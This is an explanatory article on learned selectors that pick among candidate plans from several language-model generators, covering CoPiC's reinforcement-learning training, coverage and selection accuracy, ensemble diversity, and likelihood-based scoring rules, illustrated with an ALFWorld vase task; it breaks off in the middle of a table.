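# Learned selectors that choose among candidate plans from several language-model generators, and their training by reinforcement learning

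## How planners propose and a selector chooses

A language model can list the steps for tidying a bedroom or building an army in a strategy game within seconds, and it can list different steps if asked again. But it has only general knowledge of bedrooms, so a given list may not work in a particular one. One way to address this is to have several generators each propose a plan and a second model, the learned selector, choose which one to carry out. A generator may be a language model, one sample from it, a program that it wrote, or a whole agent. Designers train the selector by reinforcement learning. The selector chooses a plan, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high reward more likely. *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Critic* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, CoPiC, for household tasks and two video games. Its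 selector is a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the open models that write its planning programs are between 13 and 610 times larger.

The household tasks come from ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a partly text-based simulator in which an agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as going to a shelf or opening a drawer. Tian and colleagues illustrate CoPiC with one of these tasks, "put some vase in safe", and show three candidate plans. The first is to go to shelf 1 and take vase 1 from it, the second is to go to drawer 1 and open it, and the third is to go to safe 1 and put vase 1 inside. In this illustration, the selector picks the second plan.

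Whether that is a good choice depends on what the agent had already seen, which the illustration leaves out. *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues) includes a sample room with a safe, five shelves and three drawers. Suppose the agent is in that room with empty hands and has already looked at shelf 1 and found no vase there. The shelf plan then fails, and so does the safe plan, because an agent must take an object before it can put it anywhere. *KnowAgent* (2024) includes this rule for language models working in ALFWorld. Only the drawer plan makes progress, even if the drawer is empty, because the agent can neither see nor use what is inside a closed drawer or safe until it opens it, according to the command descriptions in *E$^3$-Orch* (2026).

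So the agent opens drawer 1. The simulator prints what is inside, the generators read the new text and propose three new plans, and the selector chooses again. This repeats until the vase is in the safe or the agent runs out of time.

Which of the three candidate plans is best depends on the agent's situation. If vase 1 is in plain view on shelf 1, the shelf plan is best. If the agent is holding the vase and the safe is open, the safe plan finishes the task at once. The candidates are the same in both cases, so the text of a plan isn't enough to grade it.

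### The terms of reinforcement learning

An action is one command, such as opening a drawer. A plan is a sequence of actions, and a candidate plan is one of several that could be chosen for execution. An observation is what the agent receives from its environment, here a few lines of text. The state is the full condition of the room, including the contents of closed drawers. When the observation does not reveal the state, the environment is partially observable. ALFWorld is partially observable because, after an opening description that lists the furniture, the agent is told only the effect of its last command and its current location.

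Under partial observability, two rooms can produce the same text even though a vase is in drawer 1 in one room and drawer 3 in the other, so a selector that sees only that text can't make a choice that is right in both. Memory helps a good deal. Shridhar and colleagues gave their own agent a running summary of the game and a queue of recent observations. In CoPiC, the planning programs have access to a record of the objects seen so far and what the agent is holding, but the selector's prompt contains the task, the current observation and the candidate plans. The selector therefore receives some of the memory only through those plans.

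A reward is a number that the environment pays after an action or a plan. In the tasks that Tian and colleagues took from the dungeon game NetHack, the reward is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise; apply the same scheme to the vase. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and one step per plan, an agent that gets the vase into the safe with its third plan has a return of 0.81, and one that needs ten plans has a return of about 0.39. Opening the drawer gives no immediate reward, so it is worth doing only if it makes later rewards possible.

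A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *An Empirical Comparison of Neural Architectures for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines it as a probability for each action given the observation, and the best policy as the one with the highest discounted return. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from state s. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) gives both definitions for episodes of fixed length, without a discount. For a selector, the action a in Q(s, a) is a whole plan.

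An example with invented numbers illustrates what Q adds. Suppose V is 0.6 in the room where the agent has empty hands and has found no vase. The safe plan wastes a round, earning no reward and leaving the task unchanged, so its Q is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that the vase is in drawer 1. If it is, the agent needs two more plans after opening the drawer, and the value at that point is 0.9. If it is not, the value stays at 0.6. The drawer plan therefore has a Q of 0.9 × (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6), or about 0.61. Neither plan earns an immediate reward, so a selector that compared only immediate rewards would have no basis for preferring the drawer plan.

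### A selector defined

A selector is a policy whose actions are the members of a candidate set. In the notation of Tian and colleagues, I is the instruction, o is the observation, and each generator i reads both and outputs a plan pᵢ. The selector then picks plan p with probability

$$C(p \mid o, I, \{p_1, \dots, p_n\})$$

These probabilities sum to one over the candidate set, and every plan outside the set has probability zero.

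The definition does not specify how the probabilities are produced. Some selectors compute a score for each plan and turn the scores into probabilities. SayCan, an early system for robots, combined a language model's suggestions with an assessment of which skills were feasible. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) applies the GenSelect method to mathematics and programming problems. In this method, a language model reads all the candidate solutions, reasons about them in writing and ends with the number of the one it chooses. The model is also a selector, because the definition requires only that it have a probability of writing each number. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring plan is a selector that puts all its probability on one plan. Choosing a candidate at random also fits the definition, and Tian and colleagues use this as a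 baseline to measure how much their trained selector contributes.

A selector gets a new list of plans each round, whereas the buttons in an ordinary game stay the same from one move to the next. A plan's position in the list need not mean anything, since plan 2 may be a search in one round and a delivery in the next. The selector therefore has to choose based on what the plans say. This is one reason designers build selectors from language models, which can process plans that never occurred in training.

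The generators and the selector together form a single agent. Viewed from outside, this agent is a policy that maps instructions and observations to sequences of actions, so reinforcement learning applies to it as it would to any other policy.

### Three meanings of "critic"

Many papers have a component named the critic, and the name covers three quite different jobs.

In reinforcement learning proper, a critic is a value estimator. Actor-critic methods train two things side by side: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts return. The critic is commonly a learned V, as *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out. Suppose an action earns reward r and leads from state s to state s′. The advantage of the action is

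$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

that is, how much better things went than the critic had predicted. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one, and it adjusts the critic so as to shrink A². (The 2024 paper writes the formula without γ.) In other algorithms the critic estimates Q, an arrangement that *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. Either way this critic chooses nothing. An engineer could delete it after training and the actor would go on acting exactly as before.

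Elsewhere, "critic" means a judge that writes comments. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) train a language model to assess whether each action an agent is considering contributes to the task, is feasible and is efficient. The critic then grades the action from excellent to very poor and suggests a revision. The agent has to make use of this written feedback.

CoPiC's critic chooses among the candidate plans, which in reinforcement learning is the actor's job. The name is also confusing because the module contains both an actor and a critic in the reinforcement-learning sense. Tian and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They freeze the small language model and add two trainable parts to its last block. One is a set of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) matrices, small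 additions that adjust the behaviour of a frozen model. This part serves as PPO's actor and picks the plan. The other is a few extra network layers, which serve as PPO's critic.

The conference version, *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Selector* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2026), dropped the name. It presents the same system but uses "selector" in the title and throughout the abstract, and it keeps the acronym by taking the last capital from the middle of "SeleCtor". The new name is better, but the abstract still describes the selector as an "estimator", and estimating is the job of a different part of the system.

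### Routing, voting, fusion and critique

Selection is one of several ways to get a single output from many models. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) groups these methods by whether they combine the models before, during or after generation.

A router looks at the task and chooses one model before any plan is generated, and only that model runs. *RouterEval* (2025) gives the main attraction as avoiding the computation needed to run every model and compare the results. However, a router never sees a plan. It may have learned that generator 2 is usually good with vases, and it will send a vase task there even when generator 2 proposes to put a vase in the safe while holding nothing. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) states that routing is limited by the performance of the chosen model. The amount saved depends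 on how much computation each plan takes. In CoPiC, a language model writes the planning programs in advance, and running three of them on a new observation requires no further queries to that model, so a router in front of them would save very little.

Voting happens after the answers are generated and picks the most common one without examining its content. It works well when correct answers agree and wrong ones vary, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Toshniwal and colleagues report both outcomes, using eight answers per problem from one small model. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, a single answer is right 45% of the time, the majority answer 63%, and their trained selector's choice 65%, so the selector adds almost nothing to voting. On the harder HMMT 2025 problems, the majority answer is right 25% of the time, no better than a single answer, while the selector reaches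 36%. They use voting only for mathematics, not for programming. Plans are more like programs in this respect, because two equivalent plans can differ in wording and order, and counting identical texts would treat them as different.

A selector can still act partly like a vote. CoPiC draws a plan at random in proportion to its score, with one entry per generator. If two of three generators propose the same plan and all three entries score equally, that plan has a two-thirds chance of being chosen, whatever its merits.

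Fusion writes a new answer out of the candidates. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) object that picking one sample discards whatever was useful in the others, and they have a language model combine the most informative elements of all of them. In the vase example, suppose vase 1 is on shelf 1 and the safe is open. The shelf plan followed by the safe plan is a complete solution, and a fuser could write it all at once. A selector has to choose the shelf plan now and depend on a generator to propose the safe plan next time. But if the safe is closed, the fuser has to add a step to open it, which neither plan contains, and then it is doing the planning itself. Toshniwal and colleagues, who chose selection over fusion, cite a finding that fused answers are often copies of one of the inputs. They also chose selection because a checker can mark fixed candidates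 right or wrong once, before training starts, whereas a fuser keeps producing new answers that usually need checking too.

Critique followed by revision can also produce an action outside the candidate set. In Yang and colleagues' system, the agent drafts five actions, the critic comments on each, and the agent then writes the action it will take, which need not be one of the five. They compared the critic with a numerical discriminator, a model trained to rate how closely an action matches an expert's. The same untrained 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 12.7 over three text environments without help, 23.6 with the discriminator and 61.4 with the trained critic. This fits the idea that rating a weak agent's drafts cannot supply an action the agent never thought of. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the critic learned from comments that GPT-4 wrote with an expert's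 solution in view, and these contain much more information than a rating. Comments also don't help by themselves, since the agent's average fell to 10.2 when it criticised its own drafts.

### Two hard cases

There are good reasons to let a selector reject every plan, even though this seems to break the definition, which requires it to pick one. Rho (2025), in *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, points out that a model trained on comparisons learns which of two answers is better but not whether either is acceptable, so when all the candidates are bad, it still picks the least bad one. Rho adds that on hard problems this danger grows with the number of candidates. A simple calculation suggests why. If each bad plan has a 5% chance of passing as acceptable, independently of the others, then at least one of 16 bad plans will pass 56% of the time.

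Rho's remedy is to add an outside option, "none of these", to the candidate set. This also repairs the definition, because the selector is again a policy over a set, now with n + 1 members. The repair works only if choosing "none of these" has a defined effect in the environment, such as sending the agent to explore, asking the generators for new plans or ending the task. The option then has a Q like any other plan, and the selector should choose it when that Q is the highest in the set.

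Selectors like CoPiC's normalise their scores to sum to one, so adding the same amount to every plan's raw score doesn't change the resulting probabilities. Three hopeless plans therefore get the same probabilities as three excellent ones with the same gaps between their raw scores. Such a selector can reject all the plans only if it has a fixed point to compare them with, which the outside option provides.

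The other hard case is a judge that picks a plan and then edits it. *RouterEval* describes a well-known related method, in which a ranking step passes the best candidates to a second model that writes a polished final answer. As a whole, such a judge is not a selector, because the agent may carry out a plan that none of the planners proposed, but it can be treated as a selector followed by another generator. The judge has planned if its edit changes the actions the agent executes, for example by inserting the missing step that opens the safe. If it only corrects the spelling of a command, the agent still executes the candidate's actions, so the edit counts as part of selection.

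The distinction affects training because the reward for an edited plan reflects both the pick and the edit. A selector trained on that reward learns to favour plans that the editor repairs well, which may be poor plans without the editor. To avoid this, a designer can put the edited plan back into the candidate set to compete with the original. The final choice is then selection in the strict sense, from a larger set of plans.

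### The ceiling at one step, and over many

A limit follows directly from the definition. Fix how the agent will continue after this round. The expected return of the selector's choice is an average of the candidates' values, weighted by its probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest thing in it:

$$\sum_i C(p_i \mid o, I, \{p_1, \dots, p_n\})\, Q(o, p_i) \le \max_i Q(o, p_i)$$

Here Q(o, pᵢ) is the expected return of plan pᵢ given what the agent has observed. Training the selector cannot raise this ceiling. If all three generators propose filling the safe when the agent is holding nothing, the agent will try to do it. Toshniwal and colleagues report the corresponding ceiling for their contest problems. On HMMT 2025, at least one of the eight answers is right for 53% of the problems, so no selector could score higher than 53%, and theirs scores 36%.

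A selector can outperform its best generator over a series of choices, even though it cannot do better than the best available plan at any single step. Suppose one generator can only search, another can only pick things up and a third can only put things down. Each alone fails every vase task, but a selector that calls on them in the right order succeeds.

Something close to this appears in the programs that Tian and colleagues print for ALFWorld's simplest type of task, picking up an object and placing it. Program 1 has no command for taking an object. Program 2 takes the object and carries it to its destination, but never opens the destination if it is closed. Program 3 opens the destination, but its only command for walking anywhere is a general one to explore. If the task is to put a vase in a closed safe, each program appears to get stuck by itself. Together, however, they cover the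 necessary steps. Program 2 can bring the vase to the safe, program 3 can open the safe, and program 1 can then put the vase inside, because it begins by putting down whatever the agent is holding at the spot where it stands. CoPiC solved all the test tasks of this type.

Experimental results also suggest that the selector combines programs across steps, though less decisively than the code does. In a StarCraft II task, where the agent must produce a given list of units, Tian and colleagues froze the trained selector and had the language model write new programs for it. With one program, the success rate was 67% on the easy version and 33% on the two harder ones. With two, three or four programs, it was 100% on all three versions. Combining programs across steps would explain the improvement, but so would the greater chance that a larger set includes a program that succeeds on its own, and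 the comparison does not separate these explanations.

A selector can combine agents within an episode only if it chooses more than once during that episode. Afshar and Pacchiano also use the word "selector", for an algorithm that picks one of several learning agents and lets it play a whole episode. They aim to do about as well as the best single agent without knowing in advance which one that is, and they give a guarantee for this. In a vase task with the three specialists, matching the best single agent would not help, because even that agent always fails.

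When the selector chooses a plan at every step instead of only once, the programs can undo each other's work. Program 1 puts down whatever the agent is holding, wherever the agent is. If the selector picks program 1's plan just after program 2 has lifted the vase off the shelf, the agent puts the vase back, and this can repeat until the episode ends.

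## Candidates from several generators

Designers use several generators to make it more likely that at least one candidate plan will work. A second generator lets the system solve more tasks only if it succeeds on some that the first fails, so two good generators that fail on the same tasks solve no more together than either does alone.

### Coverage and selection accuracy

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate is right. Selection accuracy is the share of those covered tasks on which the selector picks a right candidate. The agent needs both, so

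$$\text{success} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy}$$

Suppose three generators are each right on 60% of tasks and their errors are independent. All three fail on 0.4³ = 6.4% of tasks, so coverage is 93.6%. A selector that picks a right plan on 80% of the covered tasks succeeds on 0.936 × 0.8 = 74.9% of all tasks, about 15 points more than any one generator. To match a single generator, it must pick a right plan on 0.6 / 0.936 = 64.1% of the covered tasks.

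A random pick also achieves 64.1% here, because it succeeds 60% of the time when the three generators are equally good. Selection accuracy can therefore make a selector look better than it is. On 21.6% of tasks, all three plans are right, so any choice succeeds. On the 72% of tasks with both right and wrong plans, the selector in this example is right 74% of the time, compared with 53% for a random pick.

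If the three generators make identical errors, coverage stays at 60% and selection adds nothing, because the candidates for each task are either all right or all wrong. Real generators fall between this case and full independence. For example, if they behave identically on half the tasks and independently on the other half, coverage is 76.8%.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, measured both quantities on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, using five programs per problem from one model. The first program was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one of the five was right 84.1% of the time, so always taking the first gives a selection accuracy of 86%. Having a language model read all five and choose one raised this to 90%, and running the problem's public tests raised it to 96%. The language model replaced 199 wrong first programs with right ones, but also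 replaced 98 right ones with wrong ones. Selecting by the tests corrected 235 wrong first programs without replacing any right ones with wrong ones.

The formula fits tasks with a single choice, but not the vase example. The three CoPiC programs can finish that task together, even though coverage would be zero if only complete solutions counted.

### Sources of variety

The main ways to get different candidates, in rough order from least to most varied, are to draw repeated samples from one model, have one model write several programs, use different models, or use different agents. The evidence is better for the two ends of this ranking than for the middle.

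Repeated samples are the easiest to get, but they tend to share a model's habitual mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and separated each model's average error on a question from the independent variation among its samples. Drawing more samples does not remove the average error, because every sample shares it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu found that all five samples gave the same answer 87.5% of the time, and coverage was only 3 points higher than the accuracy of the first sample.

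CoPiC has one model write several planning programs. Each program fixes a strategy, so two programs can differ in which steps they handle, as the three in the vase example do. But if the model wrongly treats a safe as always open, the same error may appear in every program. A program also repeats its error whenever the same situation comes up, whereas a fresh sample might avoid it. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) describes a similar method, in which language models write several candidate Python programs for a planning domain. The programs solved 82% of tasks on average across 17 domains, but this result also reflects two other improvements to how the models write code. Neither this work nor CoPiC compares programs with samples directly, so placing programs above samples in the ranking is a judgement.

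Models differ in training data and design. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, formed pairs from 71 models and assumed an ideal chooser that takes the better model for each text. Pairs from different model families did better than pairs from the same family, but they measured how well the models predict text, not how well they solve tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports mixing families, since it found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture make more similar errors. Accurate models also make more similar errors, so variety may shrink as generators improve.

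Models from different families do not necessarily make independent errors. In the estimation test, the average errors of two models had a correlation of about 0.65 after extreme questions were given less weight, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that if every pair of models is equally correlated, adding models reduces the error only down to a fixed limit, which may be above zero.

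### Ten agents against ten runs of one agent

Agents can differ in their tools, workflow and prompts as well as in the model they run on. In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared different agents with repeated runs of the same agent on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues for which an agent has to write a patch that passes hidden tests. They took the patches of ten agents, each of which resolved between 26% and 31% of the issues, and ran three open-source agents ten times each. At least four of the ten agents ran on GPT-4o, so their variety did not come only from the underlying models.

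DEI is a review committee that chooses among the patches using a language model without further training. For each patch, the model reads the issue, the relevant code, and the code before and after the change. It explains what the patch does and whether it conflicts with other code, then scores it from 1 to 10. DEI repeats this, usually ten times, and picks the patch with the highest average score. In the table, selection accuracy is the committee's success rate divided by coverage.

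| Candidates | Average resolved | Coverage | Committee's choice | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different agents | 26.6% | 54.3% | 35.7% | 66% |
| Ten runs of Agentless | 20.4% | 34.7% | 26.0% | 75% |
| Ten runs of Aider | 21.7% | 38.0% | 24.7% | 65% |
| Ten runs of Moatless | 15.9% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 75% |

The ten different agents together resolved 28 points more than their average, compared with 14 to 19 points for ten runs of one agent. The advantage is less clear as a ratio. Ten runs of Moatless together resolved 2.2 times its average, slightly more than the 2.0 times for the ten agents, so rerunning an erratic agent can also produce considerable variety.

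The committee recovered about a third of the gap between the ten agents' average and their coverage, which was enough to beat every individual agent. The 34.3% in the paper's abstract comes from a separate committee of four open-source agents, the best of which resolved 27.3% alone. Current agents are far stronger, so the comparisons matter more now than the success rates.

Most of the benefit came from the first few agents. With five agents, coverage was 48.3% and the committee resolved 35.0%. Five more agents raised coverage by 6 points but the committee's result by only 0.7, because selection accuracy fell from 72% to 66%. Adding agents also adds wrong patches, and the committee can mistakenly give any of them a high score.

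### The popularity trap

Choosing the answer that most generators agree on can fail badly when the generators make the same mistakes. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, tested ten code models from five families on LiveCodeBench and two sets of Java bugs, HumanEval-Java and Defects4J. Each model wrote ten answers to every problem, giving 100 candidates per problem. An answer counted as correct if it passed the problem's tests.

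On Defects4J, which contains bugs from real projects, the best single model fixed 112 of 525 bugs and the ten models together fixed 205, or 83% more. On the other two benchmarks, the ten models together solved 16% and 19% more problems than the best single model. These comparisons favour the ten models, because they had 100 attempts per problem in total and the single model had ten.

The researchers then tried several rules for cutting the pool to ten candidates, reasoning that developers are unlikely to review more. One rule kept the ten candidates that most resembled the rest of the pool. On Defects4J, this left a correct fix for only 25 bugs with one measure of similarity and 22 with another, while taking the first answer from each model left a correct fix for 97. The models often wrote similar wrong fixes, so a rule that favors similarity can fill the list with versions of one mistake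 and discard a correct fix that only one model found. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this problem the popularity trap.

Their best rule selects for diversity. It scores every candidate, starts with the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, then repeatedly adds the candidate that differs most from those already selected. With the best of five scoring measures, the ten selected candidates included a correct fix for 167 Defects4J bugs, about 80% of the ceiling. The other measures gave between 152 and 164. The comparison with a single model is fairer here because both sides have ten candidates per bug, and 167 is still well above the single model's 112. On HumanEval-Java the rule reached over 95% of the ceiling for the five smaller models, but on LiveCodeBench it did about as well as taking the first answer from each model.

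The diversity rule keeps ten candidates per problem, and the study counts a success if any of them passes the tests. The rule shortens the list while preserving coverage. An agent that can carry out only one plan, and has no tests to run first, would still need a selector to choose from those ten.

### The gap in 2026

Measurements from 2026 still show a gap between the best single model and a perfect choice for each question, though its size varies widely. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. The best model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Choosing the best model for each question would give 88.8%, and choosing the best answer after every model had written one would give 91.7%. Choosing from ten answers per model would give 95.2%.

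The ceiling is 88.8% for a router and 91.7% for a selector. Suppose two models each have an even chance of solving a question, independently of each other. A router will succeed half the time whichever model it picks, but a perfect selector will succeed 75% of the time, because at least one of the two answers will be right that often.

The router's ceiling is also easy to overestimate. The model with the best record over ten attempts at a question may just have been lucky, so its record overstates how well it would do next time. Fowler and colleagues correct for this, which lowers the average ceiling from 89.4% to 88.8% and the ceiling on one programming benchmark from 53.6% to 49.1%. Most of them work at Martian, which sells model routing and would benefit from a higher ceiling, but this correction lowers it.

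The benchmark closest to planning is Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks on a command line. The best model solved 40.8% of these tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 57.4% of tasks when every model tried once, and on 74.2% when every model tried ten times. The 74.2% figure assumes a free judge that always recognizes a successful attempt among the 210 per task, and the attempts alone cost about 47 times as much as a single attempt by the best model.

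The gap can be much smaller when a few strong models do well on most questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 615 questions. The best model scored 88.4%, and choosing the best of the three answers to each question would give 92.8%.

Weaker models can show very large gaps, but some of that may be luck. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models and found gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points. The largest was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where at least one model was right 91.3% of the time. If all eight had guessed at random, at least one would have been right about 90% of the time. The 20-point gap on GSM8K, where models must work out a number, is better evidence that the models have different strengths. Routers that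 saw only the question recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the gaps, but a selector could recover more because it also sees the answers.

Limits on answer length can also affect the gap. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open-weight models up to 4,096 tokens per answer and found gaps of 3.5 points on GSM8K, 12.8 on harder mathematics and 27.8 on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond gap is far larger than the 3 points Hu got from five samples of one model on the same questions, which fits the idea that different models add more variety. But unfinished answers counted as wrong, and one model ran out of tokens on 60% of the GPQA questions, so a longer limit might change the gap considerably.

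### Choosing which generators to include

The best set of generators depends on what combines their outputs. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, prove this with an artificial yes-or-no question. The combiner has a private hint about the answer. Two generators each give a label that is no better than a coin flip, but the hint is right exactly when their labels agree, so a combiner that knows this can always work out the answer. Two other generators are each right 80% of the time, so choosing by accuracy would favour them, but they cannot make the combiner right every time.

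This combiner writes its own answer, but a selector has to return one of the labels it receives, and that restriction reverses the ranking. The two coin-flip proposers agree 90% of the time and are both wrong in half of those cases, so at least one is right on only 55% of questions, compared with 96% for the two accurate proposers. A set of generators that works well for fusion may therefore work poorly for selection.

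Their experiments, which also use combiners that write new answers, show the same dependence. On competition mathematics, they gave two language models, Aya and AceReason, the answers from all 40 combinations of model and prompt. Aya's combined answer was right 65.8% of the time, and AceReason's 31.3%. AceReason reached 50.2% when given answers from five well-chosen proposers instead. Aya was the weakest of the eight models at solving the problems alone, so a model's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how well it combines answers.

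Choosing generators that add coverage is a sensible start for a selector. Shihab and colleagues analyse a simple method that begins with one model and repeatedly adds the model that solves the most tasks that all the current models fail. They prove that this achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in coverage for the same number of added models. The guarantee does not apply to the success rate, because the selector still has to pick the right candidates.

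An extra generator cannot lower coverage if the others keep proposing the same plans, but it lowers the overall success rate when selection accuracy falls by a larger proportion than coverage rises. A weak generator can easily cause this because it adds more wrong candidates than right ones. Suppose the selector that succeeds on 74.9% of tasks with three generators is given a fourth that is right on only 20% of tasks, independently of the rest. The fourth generator proposes a right plan on a fifth of the tasks where the selector used to fail, which is 5.0% of all tasks. If the selector switches to that plan half the time, it gains 2.5 points. But the fourth generator also proposes a wrong plan on four fifths of the tasks where the selector used to succeed, which is 59.9% of all tasks. If the selector switches to the wrong plan just one time in 20, it loses 3.0 points, and its overall success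 rate falls.

A weak generator may still be worth including if it solves tasks that the others cannot. In the study of code models, the smaller CodeLlama fixed fewer than half as many Defects4J bugs as the best small model, but it fixed two that no other small model did. When places on the shortlist are limited, however, adding a weak generator can reduce the number of bugs fixed. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues formed all 45 pairs of their models and gave each model in a pair an equal share of the shortlist. On Defects4J, 17 pairs did worse than their better member alone. Adding the smaller CodeLlama to the larger DeepSeek model lost 15 fixes, while adding the larger Qwen model to the same model gained 22.

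## How a selector scores a plan

A selector uses a scoring rule to give each candidate plan a number or a rank. The ideal score would be Q, the return the agent can expect from carrying out the plan. The selector cannot measure Q directly, so it uses something easier to compute, such as how natural the plan's text is or how likely a language model is to call the plan good. A scoring rule is misleading when it ranks the plans differently from Q.

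### Feasibility times relevance

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan for a robot in an office kitchen. Its candidates are single skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can, and each skill has a short description ℓ. For an instruction i in state s, the score of a skill is

$$p(\ell \mid i)\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)$$

The first factor is relevance, the probability that a language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step. The second is feasibility, given by a value function trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its value is the skill's probability of success. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two, SayCan adds that skill's description to the prompt, and the scoring repeats until "done" scores highest.

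The vase example shows why the second factor matters. Suppose the agent has empty hands and has found no vase on shelf 1. The language model gives the shelf plan 0.5, the safe plan 0.4 and the drawer plan 0.1. If their chances of success are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.95, the products are 0.010, 0.004 and 0.095. The drawer plan has by far the highest product, even though the language model ranked it last.

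Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions and had human raters judge whether the chosen skills formed a valid plan. Using the full score produced valid plans for 84% of the instructions, compared with 67% using only the language model's factor. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that tested whether the system accounted for the current situation, for example by starting with the task partly done. On these, the full score produced 7 valid plans and the language model's factor alone produced 2. On simply worded instructions that named the object and the destination, both produced valid plans for 14 of 15.

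A feasible skill may not help with the task. Every closed drawer in the room is easy to open, so only the language model's factor can direct the robot toward the goal. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the value function. On long tasks the robot often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests such as one for a snack that isn't an apple. Having the language model write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped with these.

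Multiplying the two factors also gives more weight to whichever one varies more. If the language model's probabilities range from 0.001 to 0.5 and the chances of success range from 0.3 to 0.9, the probabilities can change a score 500-fold, while the chances of success can change it only threefold.

Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, added a third factor for payoff, so that the score becomes

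$$\log\left(p_{\text{say}} \times p_{\text{can}} \times p_{\text{pay}}\right)$$

They trained small language models to predict each action's feasibility and payoff, using several hundred expert plans per environment. For payoff, the last action of an expert plan is labeled 1, and the label shrinks by a constant factor with each step back from the end. Actions taken from other plans are labeled 0. With the factor of 0.6 in their example, a correct action six steps before the end is labeled only 0.05, so a small prediction error can make it look useless.

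The feasibility model learns to pick out the expert's next action from a set that includes actions the expert took at other times. Some of those actions may also have been feasible. If the expert opened drawer 1 and then drawer 2, opening drawer 2 first can count as infeasible in the training data. The "can" factor therefore partly measures similarity to the expert's choices.

The payoff factor helped, though usually less than feasibility did. In a grid world where the agent unlocks doors to fetch objects, one language model reached the goal in 62 of 100 tasks when it chose each action by relevance alone. Adding feasibility raised this to 81, and also adding payoff raised it to 88. In the three other settings, payoff added 2 or 3 successes. It did more to shorten plans. In a task of putting blocks in bowls, it raised the number of successful plans as short as the expert's from 40 to 48.

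The factors can correct each other. The payoff model gives "done task" a high score even when the task is unfinished, but the feasibility model offsets this with a low score. Because the scores are multiplied, however, one wrongly low score can rule out a good plan. When Hazra and colleagues changed the block task, for instance by using new colours or more blocks, another language model succeeded 94 times out of 100 using relevance alone, but only 18 times when both learned factors were included.

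### The likelihood of a plan's text

CoPiC scores a plan by how likely a language model is to generate it. Tian and colleagues took this rule from TWOSOME, a system for training a language model to act in simulated kitchens and homes (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*). The model reads the prompt followed by a candidate plan, without generating any text, and the selector looks up the probability the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word).

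Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but this penalises long plans because every factor is below 1. Tan and colleagues give the example of "serve the dish" scoring above the longer "pick up the tomato" when the agent needs the tomato. CoPiC therefore adds up the log-probabilities and divides by the plan's number of words, Wᵢ:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{W_i} \sum_k \log P(w_i^k \mid d, w_i^1, \dots, w_i^{k-1})$$

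Here d is the prompt and the w's are the plan's tokens. A softmax then turns these averages into shares that sum to one:

$$\text{score}(p_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The table applies both versions to three invented plans.

| Plan | Total log-probability | Words | Share without division | Average per word | Share with division | Share if B appears twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
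| A | −6 | 4 | 99.7% | −1.5 | 33.8% | 23.2% |
| B | −12 | 10 | 0.2% | −1.2 | 45.7% | 62.7% (both copies) |
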